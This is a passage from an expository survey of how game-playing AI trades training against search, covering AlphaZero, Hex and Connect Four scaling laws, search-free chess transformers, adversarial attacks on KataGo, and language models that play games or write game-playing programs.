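A trained network can replace some of the search that a program would otherwise do during a game. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go, is a clear example because its network learns by imitating the program's own searches.

### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero starts with the rules, a network with random parameters and no human games. For any position, the network gives each legal move a probability (the policy) and estimates the result (the value). The program then plays against itself, choosing each move by Monte Carlo tree search. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, describes a small chess program of this type, which always explores the move with the highest value of:

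average result + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

As before, *N* is the number of simulations through the position and *n* is the number through the move. The new term, *P*, is the network's probability for the move, so moves with a high *P* get most of the early simulations. The search scores each new position it reaches with the network's value estimate.

Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A wins a pawn, but the search finds a dangerous reply to it. Of 800 simulations, 200 end up going to A, 520 to B and 80 to C. These shares (25%, 65% and 10%) become the network's target for that position, and the training procedure measures the mismatch as:

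−(0.25 × ln 0.6 + 0.65 × ln 0.3 + 0.10 × ln 0.1) ≈ 1.14

It then adjusts the parameters to reduce this number, which is lowest, at about 0.86, when the network's probabilities equal the shares. A similar term trains the value estimate to predict the game's final result.

After many such corrections, the network immediately rates moves like B above the alternatives, and the next search can use its simulations to look for problems further ahead. Training therefore stores part of what earlier searches found, in a form that also applies to new positions.

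Braun tried to save computation by searching easy positions less. With about the same average amount of search, the training targets came closer to those of a deep search, but the program learned more slowly and trailed comparable runs by 60 to 100 Elo points. Braun suggests that the network could already predict the answers in the easy positions. A network learns little from a search that only confirms its first choice.

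### How much the network leaves to search

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 with its network alone, according to DeepMind's 2017 paper. Search therefore added more than 2,000 points. Even without it, the network was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan (3,144), an earlier version that had beaten a professional player using search.

DeepMind also compared AlphaZero with the Stockfish of the time, which used alpha-beta search and a hand-written evaluation. AlphaZero examined far fewer positions per second, but its rating rose more steeply as both programs got more thinking time. The programs differed in both search and evaluation, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the steeper rise.

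Braun's program gives a more detailed curve for a single trained network. The ratings come from 100-game matches against Stockfish 13 with fixed node limits and use Meloni's measurements as the scale.

| Searches per move | Rating | Average gain per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | – |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 57 |
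| 100,000 | 3,251 | 41 |

The first 100 searches added about 800 points, half of the total gain. The larger searches evaluated several positions at once to save time. This makes the choice of positions slightly worse, so the last two gains may be a little too low.

Training took 2.5 days on one machine with eight consumer graphics cards, rented for $43.20. Braun estimates that training used about 100 billion searches. At 100,000 searches per move, the finished program would run as many searches in a million moves, or roughly 19,000 games. A program that plays only a few games therefore uses most of its computation in training, while one that analyses games for the public can soon use far more during play.

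### Jones's exchange rate in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measures how much search a given amount of training can replace. Jones used Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The rules are the same on any size of board, so the difficulty is easy to vary.

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. The limit on training compute rose from 10^12 arithmetic operations on the smallest board to 10^17 on the largest. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training and played 1,024 games between each pair, about 700 million in all. Jones assigned a rating of zero to MoHex, another program, which can play perfectly on these boards.

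On every board, the best rating for a given amount of training compute followed the same pattern. It stayed at the level of random play, then rose steadily, and levelled off at perfect play. Each increase in board size, such as from 7×7 to 8×8, had three effects:

- A network needed four times the compute to improve on random play at all.
- It needed seven times the compute to reach perfect play.
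- The gap between random and perfect play grew by 500 Elo points.

On the rising part of the curve, ten times the training compute added 500 points. Jones summarised this as a player with twice its opponent's compute winning about two thirds of the games, which corresponds to a lead of 120 points. The fitted slope is a little steeper, at about 150 points per doubling, which gives an expected score of 70%.

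Paul Christiano pointed out to Jones that a very simple game gives the same two-thirds win rate. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins, so a player with twice as much compute wins two thirds of the time. Perhaps a Hex network similarly has a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and the better strategy wins, but Jones thought the match could also be a coincidence. The steeper fitted slope is some reason to think the match is a coincidence.

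These results all used 64 nodes of search per move. On the 9×9 board, Jones also varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes and found that each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about a 15-fold cut in search compute at the same strength. At that rate, about 200 times the training compute would allow a cut from 512 nodes to one. Further training can still make the program stronger, but the search can't shrink below one node because the program has to run the network at least once to choose a move.

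Jones had expected search compute to be much cheaper than training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation was that search has to deal only with the position on the board, while training has to prepare for every position that might arise. The total bill also depends on how much the program will play. Let *T* be the training compute, *s* the search compute per move and *M* the number of moves the program will ever make. At Jones's rate, keeping the strength constant requires:

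*s* = constant × *T*^(−1.18)

Let *T* be the computation used in training, *s* the search computation per move, and *M* the number of moves the program will play in its lifetime. If the *s* needed for a given strength is proportional to 1/*T*^1.18, where 1.18 is the base-10 logarithm of 15, then the total, *T* + *M* × *s*, is lowest when *M* × *s* is about 0.85 *T* (1/1.18). Reaching that strength with the least total computation would therefore take almost as much computation for search over the program's lifetime as for training. A program that will play a billion moves should have much more training, and much less search per move, than one that will play a thousand.

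This calculation works only where the exchange rate between training and search holds. As search increased, each saved network's rating in Jones's experiments followed an S-shaped curve, which flattened even for networks well short of perfect play. A designer therefore can't keep cutting training and making up for it with more search.

### Connect Four, Pentago and two games that break the pattern

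In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) repeated this kind of experiment with Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players take turns placing a piece and then rotating a quarter of the board, aiming to line up five pieces. They trained every configuration six times and rated more than 2,000 agents, each using 300 simulations per move. Playing strength grew as a power of both network size and training compute. The Elo figures in the table follow from the exponents.

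| | Connect Four | Pentago |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent for network size | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Elo per doubling of network size | 106 | 105 |
| Exponent for training compute | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Elo per doubling of training compute | 66 | 66 |

The size figures apply to networks trained until they stop improving, and the compute figures to networks of the best size for each budget. The close agreement between the two games is striking because they are so different, with at most seven moves per position in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago. But the gain from training compute is less than half of Jones's figure for Hex. At 66 points per doubling, a player with twice the compute scores 59%, so the two-thirds rule does not hold for board games in general. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, but suggested that the games themselves or the shape of the networks might be responsible.

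Dividing the exponents shows how best to use a larger training budget. With ten times the compute, the network should be about four times larger (10^0.62), and training should stop well before the network stops improving. By this rule, AlphaGo Zero's and AlphaZero's networks were up to 100 times too small for their training budgets. However, the rule comes from much simpler games and a simpler type of network. It also doesn't account for the time limit during play, when a larger network allows fewer simulations. When Neumann and Gros gave all their Connect Four agents the same compute per move, larger networks helped only up to a certain size, which was larger for bigger budgets. The same trade-off determines whether a slower evaluation function is worth using in a chess engine.

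In some games, a program's rating rises steadily with network size and then falls. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found this in checkers and in Oware, a game in which players capture seeds from pits. The programs had not reached perfect play, since Oware networks trained with different settings got higher ratings.

The proposed explanation starts from how often each position occurs in training. In Connect Four and Pentago, the most common positions come early, because games then diverge into a huge number of different positions. In Oware and checkers, players remove pieces until few are left, so many different games end in the same nearly empty positions. The larger Oware networks predicted these late positions better than smaller ones did, but they predicted early positions worse. The largest network at first improved on early positions and then lost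 some of that ability. Even an unguided search can often solve an almost finished game, so the large networks were losing knowledge of early positions while storing knowledge that search could supply with little computation.

The evidence is a correlation in two games, much clearer in Oware than in checkers. In 2022 the same researchers had suspected that the cause was the way their program represented Oware positions as numbers. Removing late positions from training does not fix the problem in Oware, and it can be harmful. An earlier version of Braun's chess program left late positions out of training and searched them less, and it often failed to win from winning positions.

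### More search with a frozen network

Alsakka's white paper *Efficient Thinking* (2026) compares search, data and network size using one chess program. Alsakka posted the paper on the TalkChess forum in July, with the code and the trained network. The network has 3.45 million parameters and learned from up to 395 million positions evaluated by Stockfish. Alsakka then froze the network so that only the search changed.

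| Simulations per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 2448 |
| 800 | 2734 ± 76 |
| 1,600 | 2780 ± 82 |
| 3,200 | 2839 ± 76 |
| 6,400 | 2903 ± 82 |
| 12,800 | 2967 ± 115 |

The first 800 simulations added 286 points, and each of the next four doublings added an average of 58, with no sign of levelling off. Training on eight times as many positions added about 90 points. Doubling the size of the network added 32 points, which is well within the margin of error.

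Alsakka concludes that search matters far more than data, and data far more than network size. The experiment supports the claim about search over the ranges it covers, but not the ranking of the other two. Increasing the data eightfold amounts to three doublings, worth 30 points each, and doubling the network size once gained 32. The comparison also leaves out when the extra work is done. Extra data adds work once, before play, whereas 12,800 simulations took about 14 seconds on every move, compared with 0.002 seconds for the network alone.

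The ratings are uncertain. They come from games against strength-limited versions of Stockfish that had 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per move, and Alsakka warns that they do not match other rating scales. Against an earlier set of opponents, the same network rated about 2150 without search and 2800 with it, a gain of 650 points instead of 286. In another of Alsakka's tests, ratings of this kind made a modified search seem as strong as the ordinary one while running 4.8 times faster, but in a direct match of thousands of games it was about 200 points weaker with equal simulations and no better with equal time.

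With the same network, the program rated 2575 using alpha-beta at six plies and 2513 at seven. It reached 2749 in the same series of tests using Monte Carlo tree search with 800 simulations. Alsakka attributes the difference to averaging over many positions, which cancels some of the network's errors, whereas with alpha-beta a single bad estimate can determine the move. That might help explain AlphaZero's steeper curve, but Monte Carlo tree search is not generally better than alpha-beta, since today's Stockfish combines alpha-beta with a network and usually beats Leela.

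Braun tested whether extra search can make up for a smaller network. A compressed network with 470,000 parameters, a thirteenth as many as the original, reached a rating of 2,873 with 100,000 searches, while the full network reached 2,925 with 1,000. The small network used 100 times as many searches, and about seven times as much arithmetic, to come close to the full network's strength.

The exchange was more favourable with very short searches. A similar small network matched its larger teacher when it had 850 searches to the teacher's 64, which required about the same amount of arithmetic. In practice, however, the small network could complete only 186 searches in the time the teacher needed for 64, and with 186 it was 166 points weaker.

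### Chess without search

At the other extreme, a program can do nearly all of its computation in advance. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move for 0.05 seconds. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would take a single copy of Stockfish 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict these evaluations.

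The largest version has 270 million parameters. On each turn it estimates the value of every legal move, which takes about 30 runs of the network, and plays the move with the highest estimate without examining any replies. Ruoss and colleagues describe the blitz rating it reached against people on Lichess, 2895, as grandmaster level.

The transformer's rating depends heavily on its opponents. It rated 2895 against people but only 2299 against bots on the same site. Its teacher, Stockfish with 0.05 seconds per legal move, rated 2713 against bots. That is lower than the transformer's rating against people, which makes sense only if the two scales do not match. Dionisopoulos and colleagues list the 2895 beside the CCRL ratings of Stockfish and Leela, which are on yet another scale. The most useful comparison is between the two ratings against bots, where Stockfish's lead of 414 points shows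 that copying the results of its search into a network preserved much of its strength, but far from all of it.

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela with and without search.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Without search, Leela's value network played better than the transformer, which rated 2299. Adding a search of only 400 simulations raised Leela's rating by 440 points and AlphaZero's by 478 over their value networks alone. The programs differ in training and in how much of the game's history they receive as input, so the table doesn't reliably show which type of network is best. It does show that even strong networks gain a great deal from a short search.

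Later chess transformers have varied widely in strength. A model in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reached only 1493 in Lichess blitz, better than about half of the site's players. Pebblebed's *Introducing Nous* describes a 2026 network that drafts a whole line of play and repeatedly revises it. It is rated around 1600 on Lichess after about 2,000 games. More rounds of revision helped only at first, apparently because the drafts were unreliable. Five moves ahead, only about a quarter of the predicted line matched the game. Doubling the network's size made its predictions more accurate but did not let it usefully plan further ahead.

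A network can sometimes recognise what even a huge search misses. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela, using a transformer with 190 million parameters, was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress and drew. Stockfish searched 11 billion nodes and still evaluated its advantage at 7, when 3 normally means a better than 99% chance of winning. Its evaluation stayed above 3 for more than 100 moves. Leela also used search, but searching many more nodes did not make up for Stockfish's failure to recognise that the fortress would hold the draw.

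### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Some of a network's errors persist even with very large searches. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, by a program trained to beat it. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

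The attack won 97% of games against an undefended KataGo that used 4,096 visits (simulations) per move, and it could still win when KataGo used 10 million. That is about 17 doublings more than the 64 visits with which KataGo is already superhuman. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without computer help.

Search probably fails here because it relies on the network at every new position. If the network evaluates the ring wrongly in nearly all of them, averaging more estimates repeats the error. The search detects the danger only when it reaches the capture itself, and the network does little to steer it toward the moves that lead to it.

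The result also shows a limit of Jones's exchange rate, which comes from games between similar networks. An Elo rating assumes that a player who beats strong opponents will beat weak ones even more easily. The attackers' strategy is poor in normal play, and a beginner can easily learn to defend against it, so a single rating cannot describe these results. Jones worried about this problem in Hex and rated the networks again using only games against one top network. The pattern was similar, but that test did not include opponents trained to exploit a particular network.

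Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. In one, which KataGo's developer had already introduced, a small share of KataGo's training games started from positions with such rings. In another, the researchers trained KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, an attacker looked for a new weakness and KataGo learned to defend against it. Both defences worked against the attacks used in training, but new attackers still won often.

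| KataGo's defence | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Getting KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
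| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

More search did help the defended versions. The attack that wins two stones became much less effective at high visit counts, as did the separately trained attacker in the last row. Training that attacker to beat KataGo at 1,024 visits instead of 256 also required slightly more than four times the compute, mainly because its training games took longer. Even so, its total training took less than 5% of the compute used to train the defended KataGo.

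For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's usual type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The new version played at a professional level but still lost to ring attacks. The researchers think self-play is a more likely cause than the type of network. A program that trains only against copies of itself faces opponents with the same blind spot, so they rarely exploit the mistake, and its searches rarely produce results that would train the network to correct it.

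## Language models that choose moves, with and without search

A language model can choose moves in three ways. It can name a move directly from the position. It can reason in text, writing out candidate moves and replies before choosing one. Or a separate search program can keep the game tree and call the model at each new position to propose moves and estimate their value, much as AlphaZero's search calls its network.

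A model that answers directly uses about the same small amount of computation however hard the position is. Reasoning in text uses more, because the model runs once for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes, but the extra text isn't necessarily a search. In an external search, ordinary code decides which positions to examine and carries the results back to the current position.

### Direct answers in an unfamiliar game

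A direct answer depends almost entirely on what the model already knows. *Legal Is Not Good* (Lucca, 2026) tested cheap models on hexfolk, a two-player strategy game that no model could have seen in training because it was written in November 2026. Players capture cities and buy units on a small map of hexagons, and nothing is hidden.

Two small language models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, gave invalid moves 98% of the time when they answered in free text. When they had to pick from a numbered list of legal moves, they made no invalid moves but still lost most of their games to a player that chose at random. They tended to end their turns early with money unspent. Lucca also tested two "decision models", which give a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text, and both beat the random player.

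The rule player, which follows a list of priorities a few lines long, was a harder opponent. Lucca compared the models' results against this player with those of a search that uses no language model. The search tests promising actions by playing each one forward five turns.

| Player | Wins against the rule player | Time per decision | Model calls per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 95% | 61 ms | 0 |
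| Nimble (decision model) | 40% | 408 ms | 136 |
| Gemini (decision model) | 0% | 506 ms | 76 |
| Llama 8B, picking from a list | 0% | 545 ms | 53 |
| Ministral 3B, picking from a list | 0% | 476 ms | 38 |

The search never played the paid models directly. Based on their scores against the rule player, the search is about 570 Elo points ahead of Nimble. Nimble played only 50 games against the rule player, so its rating is uncertain by about 100 points either way.

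The search also relies on knowledge of the game, since it uses hexfolk's hand-tuned computer player to choose moves as it plays forward. A simpler search that looked one step ahead with a hand-tuned evaluation won only 30% of its games against the rule player. Lucca's budget did not cover frontier models, so the results apply only to cheap ones.

### A language model trained on Stockfish's evaluations

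Direct answers are far better when the model has been trained on the game. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer called MAV ("multi-action-value"), which has 2.7 billion parameters and the same architecture as Google's Gemini language models. But it was trained only on text records of chess, Chess960 (chess with a shuffled starting position), Connect Four and Hex, so it cannot hold a conversation.

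A full chess example in the training data asks the model to do four things:

1. Read a position and a move, and write out the position that results.
2. List legal moves from there, with a value for each.
3. Name the best move.
4. Write out the position after that move.

The values come from Stockfish, whose evaluations are in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A formula from Lichess turns them into a winning chance:

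winning chance = 1/(1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns))

An advantage of one pawn corresponds to a 59% chance of winning, and an advantage of three pawns to 75%. Schultz and colleagues divided the range of winning chances into 64 buckets and trained MAV to predict a probability for each bucket. MAV can therefore represent a risky sacrifice that will probably either win or lose. It reached a rating of 2923 when it chose moves by their average value, and 2875 when it used only the most likely bucket for each move.

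The training examples list moves in random order, so that MAV learns to judge each one independently and can still add a move it has skipped. They also name the best move, which teaches MAV to finish won games. When many moves have a winning chance near 100%, a program that uses only these values may shuffle its pieces without ever giving checkmate. Ruoss and colleagues had solved this problem in their search-free transformer by letting Stockfish break ties during play, whereas MAV learned Stockfish's choices during training.

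MAV received a great deal of chess knowledge from Stockfish, which supplied the value of every listed move as well as the best move. MAV had to learn the rules from the same examples. It learned them well enough to update the position correctly in practically all of the test puzzles and in 99.6% of randomly generated positions unlike any in normal play. Memory alone cannot explain its strength, because only 10% of the positions in its games had appeared in training, and almost none of the positions between moves 20 and 50 had.

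### Search outside the model and inside its text

For external search, Schultz and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, with MAV replacing both the network and the rules of chess. The search turns MAV's values into probabilities that favour the best moves but give every legal move some chance. At each new position, MAV writes out the position, its legal moves and their values, and the search uses the highest value as the position's value. If MAV's output doesn't follow the required format, the search avoids that branch.

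| Simulations per move | Rating | Average gain per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2923 | – |
| 100 | 2988 | – |
| 250 | 3088 | 76 |
| 500 | 3131 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 3157 | 26 |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 52 |

From 100 to 2,000 simulations, each doubling of the number of simulations added an average of 51 rating points, close to the 58 that Alsakka measured with a much smaller network. Schultz and colleagues matched the ratings to the CCRL blitz list through games against Stockfish at various skill levels, giving Stockfish two seconds per move. MAV could not achieve its 3209 rating under the list's time limits because its search was too slow for blitz.

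A basic Monte Carlo tree search that used random moves instead of a network had a rating of 805 with 100 simulations. With MAV, the rating was 2988 with the same number of simulations, so the model's knowledge added almost 2,200 points. In other games, knowledge mattered much less compared with search. The table uses a separate rating scale for each game.

| Game | MAV's lead over basic search | Further gain from 500 simulations with MAV |
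|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1,317 | 275 |
| Hex | 713 | 335 |
| Connect Four | 98 | 347 |

In Connect Four, 100 random simulations played almost as well as the trained model, and the two combined played far better than either alone. The right-hand column slightly overstates the effect of search, because the versions with search also used average values instead of the most likely bucket. In chess, this difference accounts for 50 of the 275 points.

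In internal search, MAV itself writes the search tree in a single reply. Schultz and colleagues trained it on small minimax trees, written as text with Stockfish's values. The model lists the moves in the current position, expands the best few one at a time, writes out each new position with its values, and carries the results back to the current position. It produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of test positions. In one example, MAV first ranked the wrong move highest but found the only winning move after searching its top three moves one ply deeper.

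Playing strength rose with the length of the text. However, the largest tree in these tests, four moves wide and two plies deep, had at most 21 positions (1 + 4 + 16), while the external search used up to 2,000 simulations. The prompt also fixed the tree's shape in advance, which Monte Carlo tree search does not do. The internal-search version had not learned to finish won games, so the researchers stopped its games once one side was 12 pawns ahead. Its ratings are therefore not directly comparable with those in the table above.

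### What reasoning models do when they look ahead

General-purpose reasoning models also write out moves and replies, without a fixed format. Writing them out seems to help, since *LLM Chess* (2025) found a clear gap between models that reason before answering and models that do not. It is less clear whether the text works as a search.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, studied this in four-in-a-row, played on a 4×9 board where players can place a piece on any empty square. Full reasoning was available for 14 of the 27 models in their tournament. A separate language model converted 9,696 of these reasoning texts into trees of the moves they mentioned.

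The models looked 1.0 to 3.5 plies ahead on average, compared with 4 to 6 for people in the same game. The comparison is rough because earlier researchers inferred the human figures from people's moves, not from what they said or wrote. Searching more improved play. GPT-OSS-120B built larger trees and won more often at high reasoning effort than at medium. Across models, though, the number of first moves considered predicted the win rate, while depth made no significant difference once breadth was accounted for.

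Chen and colleagues then tried to predict each model's move from its tree using two methods. The first applied minimax to the whole tree, and the second scored only the positions immediately after each candidate move. The second method predicted better for every model. When the two disagreed and one was right, the second method was right 1,236 times and minimax 512 times.

In an experiment with three models, the researchers deleted parts of the reasoning and had the model choose again:

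| Analysis of the chosen move that remained | How often the model changed its move |
|---|---|
| None | 32% to 60% |
| Only its immediate consequences | 2.5% to 4.5% |
| Deeper analysis as well | 2.1% to 3.7% |

The reasoning clearly affected the choice, but the deeper lines added almost nothing. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write out deep look-ahead without acting on it. There are two reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. A paragraph about a move's immediate consequences may already include a conclusion from the deeper analysis, and deleting the deeper analysis would then not remove its influence. The short-sighted method also counts the opponent's unfinished rows, so it captures some of what a deeper search would find.

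*TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses Go problems in which the player must find the move that saves or captures a group of stones. It poses each of 600 problems twice, once with four possible answers to choose from and once without. The table gives the percentage of correct first moves.

| Solver | Easy, four options | Easy, no options | Hard, four options | Hard, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
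| Unguided tree search, 200 simulations | 33 | 5 | 22 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52 | 28 | 34 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80 | 65 | 33 | 19 |
| KataGo, 200 visits | 97 | 49 | 58 | about 42 |

Guessing among four options would score 25%, so even with 200 simulations the unguided search did little better than guessing. On easy problems without options, Kimi wrote about 31,000 tokens per problem and solved 28%. When models failed without options, they had often never considered the right move or had dropped it after a shallow check. This fits the four-in-a-row finding that breadth matters.

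Bai and colleagues place language models between blind search and search guided by a network, which is right for the hard problems. On easy problems without options, however, Gemini solved 65% and KataGo 49%. KataGo's score is surprisingly low for a superhuman program that solved 97% of the same problems with options. It may have chosen moves elsewhere on the board, since it selects moves to win the whole game, while the benchmark accepts only the listed solutions.

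### Chess ratings of general models

Language models play chess against each other on Kaggle's Game Arena, a public platform set up with Google DeepMind. According to Chessdom, the models receive the position as text and get no tools. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) lists ratings for 39 models as of November, along with the average length and cost of a move.

| Model | Rating | Tokens per move | Cost per move |
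|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1648 | 16,255 | 16.0¢ |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1459 | 11,455 | 4.2¢ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1437 | 6,684 | 30.7¢ |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1399 | 3,436 | 1.2¢ |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1372 | 2,993 | 2.7¢ |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1315 | 9,176 | 10.7¢ |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1315 | 2,231 | 7.3¢ |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 663 | 9,265 | 3.2¢ |

Each rating is uncertain by about 30 to 55 points. Gemini 4 Carbon is clearly the strongest, but GPT-6 Astra's lead over Gemini 3.7 Flash is within the margin of error, even though its moves cost 26 times as much. Grok used four times as many tokens as Claude but was rated 652 points lower, so writing more does not guarantee better play either.

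These ratings cannot be compared with human ratings, because the scale sets the weakest model to zero. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) used a scale matched to Lichess and rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, which is 886 points above its Game Arena rating, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol at 2071.

Language models have improved quickly at chess. In *ChessArena* (2026), none of 13 earlier models could beat Maia-1100, a network that imitates amateur players. *Game Arena* (2026) used Stockfish to track the winning chances of models available in February. Gemini 3 Pro's chances kept growing as its games went on, while those of weaker models steadily declined.

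### A chess network inside a language model

Bhaskar and colleagues built Queen to play chess well and explain its moves. It joins a 240-million-parameter chess network from Leela to SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion parameters. Connecting layers let the language model use the chess network's internal representation of the board while it writes. Queen writes an explanation and then names its move, without an external search.

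The connecting layers first learned to read the board by answering questions, such as which pieces would attack a square after a given series of moves. Queen then trained on 8,602 explanations that GPT-5.6-Sol had written and Stockfish had checked for bad moves. Seven more rounds of training followed, modelled on AlphaZero's. Queen analysed the positions after three promising moves, another language model combined the analyses, and Queen learned from the combined analysis if it had an improved line of play. Stockfish again checked the moves.

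| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| Leela's network alone | 2987 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| Queen before the seven rounds | 1782 |
| The same stage, without the chess network | 514 |
| The same stage, with the network but without the board-reading questions | 514 |

Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) gives the figure for the network alone. It also calculates that removing the network lowers Queen's rating by 2,183 points, but this subtracts the rating of a partly trained model from that of the finished one. The fair comparison is with 1782, which gives a loss of 1,268 points. The loss could be larger, because another model that lost all 32 of its games was also rated 514, so that is probably the lowest rating the test can measure.

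Queen beats general models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but unlike them it contains a specialised chess network. The version that had this network but skipped the board-reading questions did as badly as the version without the network. On its own, the network is rated 290 points higher than Queen, so some of its knowledge doesn't reach Queen's written answers. Each rating comes from only 32 games and could easily be off by 100 points.

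Bhaskar and colleagues also replaced GPT-5.6-Sol's explanations with ones that a program generated from templates. The program ran a short search with Stockfish's network and described the results in terms of Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation. This version was rated 2115 at the first stage and 2497 after three more rounds, compared with 1782 and 2346 for the original. Explanations from a conventional chess program were thus at least as good a starting point as those from a frontier model at low reasoning effort.

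### The cost of a move

Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, contrasts Stockfish's calculation with the pattern recognition that language models use to narrow the search. Although a model examines fewer positions, choosing a move still takes a lot of computation because writing about each position is so computationally intensive.

In the ratings by Bhaskar and colleagues, Stockfish scores 2085 with 100 nodes per move, 2597 with 1,000 and 2838 with 3,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 2201, which Stockfish would match with an estimated 170 nodes per move. In Game Arena, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes 9,176 tokens per move, costing 10.67 cents.

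Suppose the model writes 100 tokens per second, and a rented processor core costs five cents an hour and searches a million positions per second. These are round numbers for illustration.

| | Work per move | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9,176 tokens | 92 seconds | 10.67¢ |
| Stockfish at equal strength | 170 nodes | 0.0002 seconds | less than a millionth of a cent |
| Stockfish at equal time | 92 million nodes | 92 seconds | 0.13¢ |
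| Stockfish at equal spending | 7.7 billion nodes | 2.1 hours | 10.67¢ |

Given the same time as the model, Stockfish can search about 540,000 times as many positions as it needs to match the model's strength, or about 19 more doublings. The first four doublings take it past a rating of 2800. Given the same money instead, Stockfish gets another six doublings, but when it is already searching that many positions, these would improve its play only slightly.

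The comparison combines two tests that may have used different reasoning settings, but no plausible correction would close the gap. If the model wrote ten times faster at a tenth of the price, Stockfish could still search 9 million nodes in the same time and 770 million for the same money. A stronger model changes little. Gemini 4 Carbon is 333 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro in Game Arena. If that lead were the same on the other scale, Carbon would match Stockfish at about 750 nodes, and if it were twice as large, at about 3,400. Stockfish would search either number of nodes in less than four milliseconds.

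This cost also recurs on every turn. A game of 40 moves would cost about $4.30 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Bhaskar and colleagues often paid more than $15 per game for GPT-5.6-Sol at high reasoning effort. Having a model write a chess engine instead incurs the token cost only once.

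## Language models that write game-playing programs

A language model can write a game-playing program for a small one-time cost. Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, estimate that building a chess engine in a mainstream programming language typically takes $2 to $30 of model use. The same amount would pay for the tokens Gemini 3.1 Pro needs to play about half a game to seven games of chess.

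### Writing, playing and selecting

A model rarely writes a strong program at the first attempt, so it works in a loop:

1. The model reads an existing program and the results of its games, and proposes a change to the code.
2. The new version plays a set of test games.
3. A selection rule uses the results to keep or discard the new version.
4. The model starts again from one of the better versions.

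Stockfish's developers follow much the same procedure, except that people propose the changes.

In evolutionary program search, ordinary code runs the loop of selecting, editing and scoring programs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, stores programs in a database, picks a promising one and prompts a language model to edit it. When programs are scored in several ways, AlphaEvolve switches randomly between the scores when picking, so that programs with different strengths survive. With a coding agent, the language model controls the loop, including what to change, which games to play and when to stop.

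In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) asked coding agents to write programs for an unpublished dungeon game, so the models could not have memorised a solution. Models that wrote a program in one go cleared at most 27% of the test levels on average. Letting them play the game and revise their code added between 10 and 78 percentage points, depending on the model.

Repeated testing on the same levels can also mislead the agent, because a change may help on those levels and nowhere else. In 65 of 91 sessions that the agents ended themselves, the final check of the program covered only levels that the agent had already used. Huang and Xiao paused sessions of Claude Fable 5 and continued each one twice, once with the old test levels and once with fresh ones. Fresh levels led to a better final program in all nine pairs that finished, by 12.4 percentage points on average. The same experiment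 with two other models showed no clear benefit. Most of Claude Opus 5's programs were already nearly perfect when the experiment began, and Claude Sonnet 5 often ignored the test levels altogether.

### Evolving search and game knowledge separately

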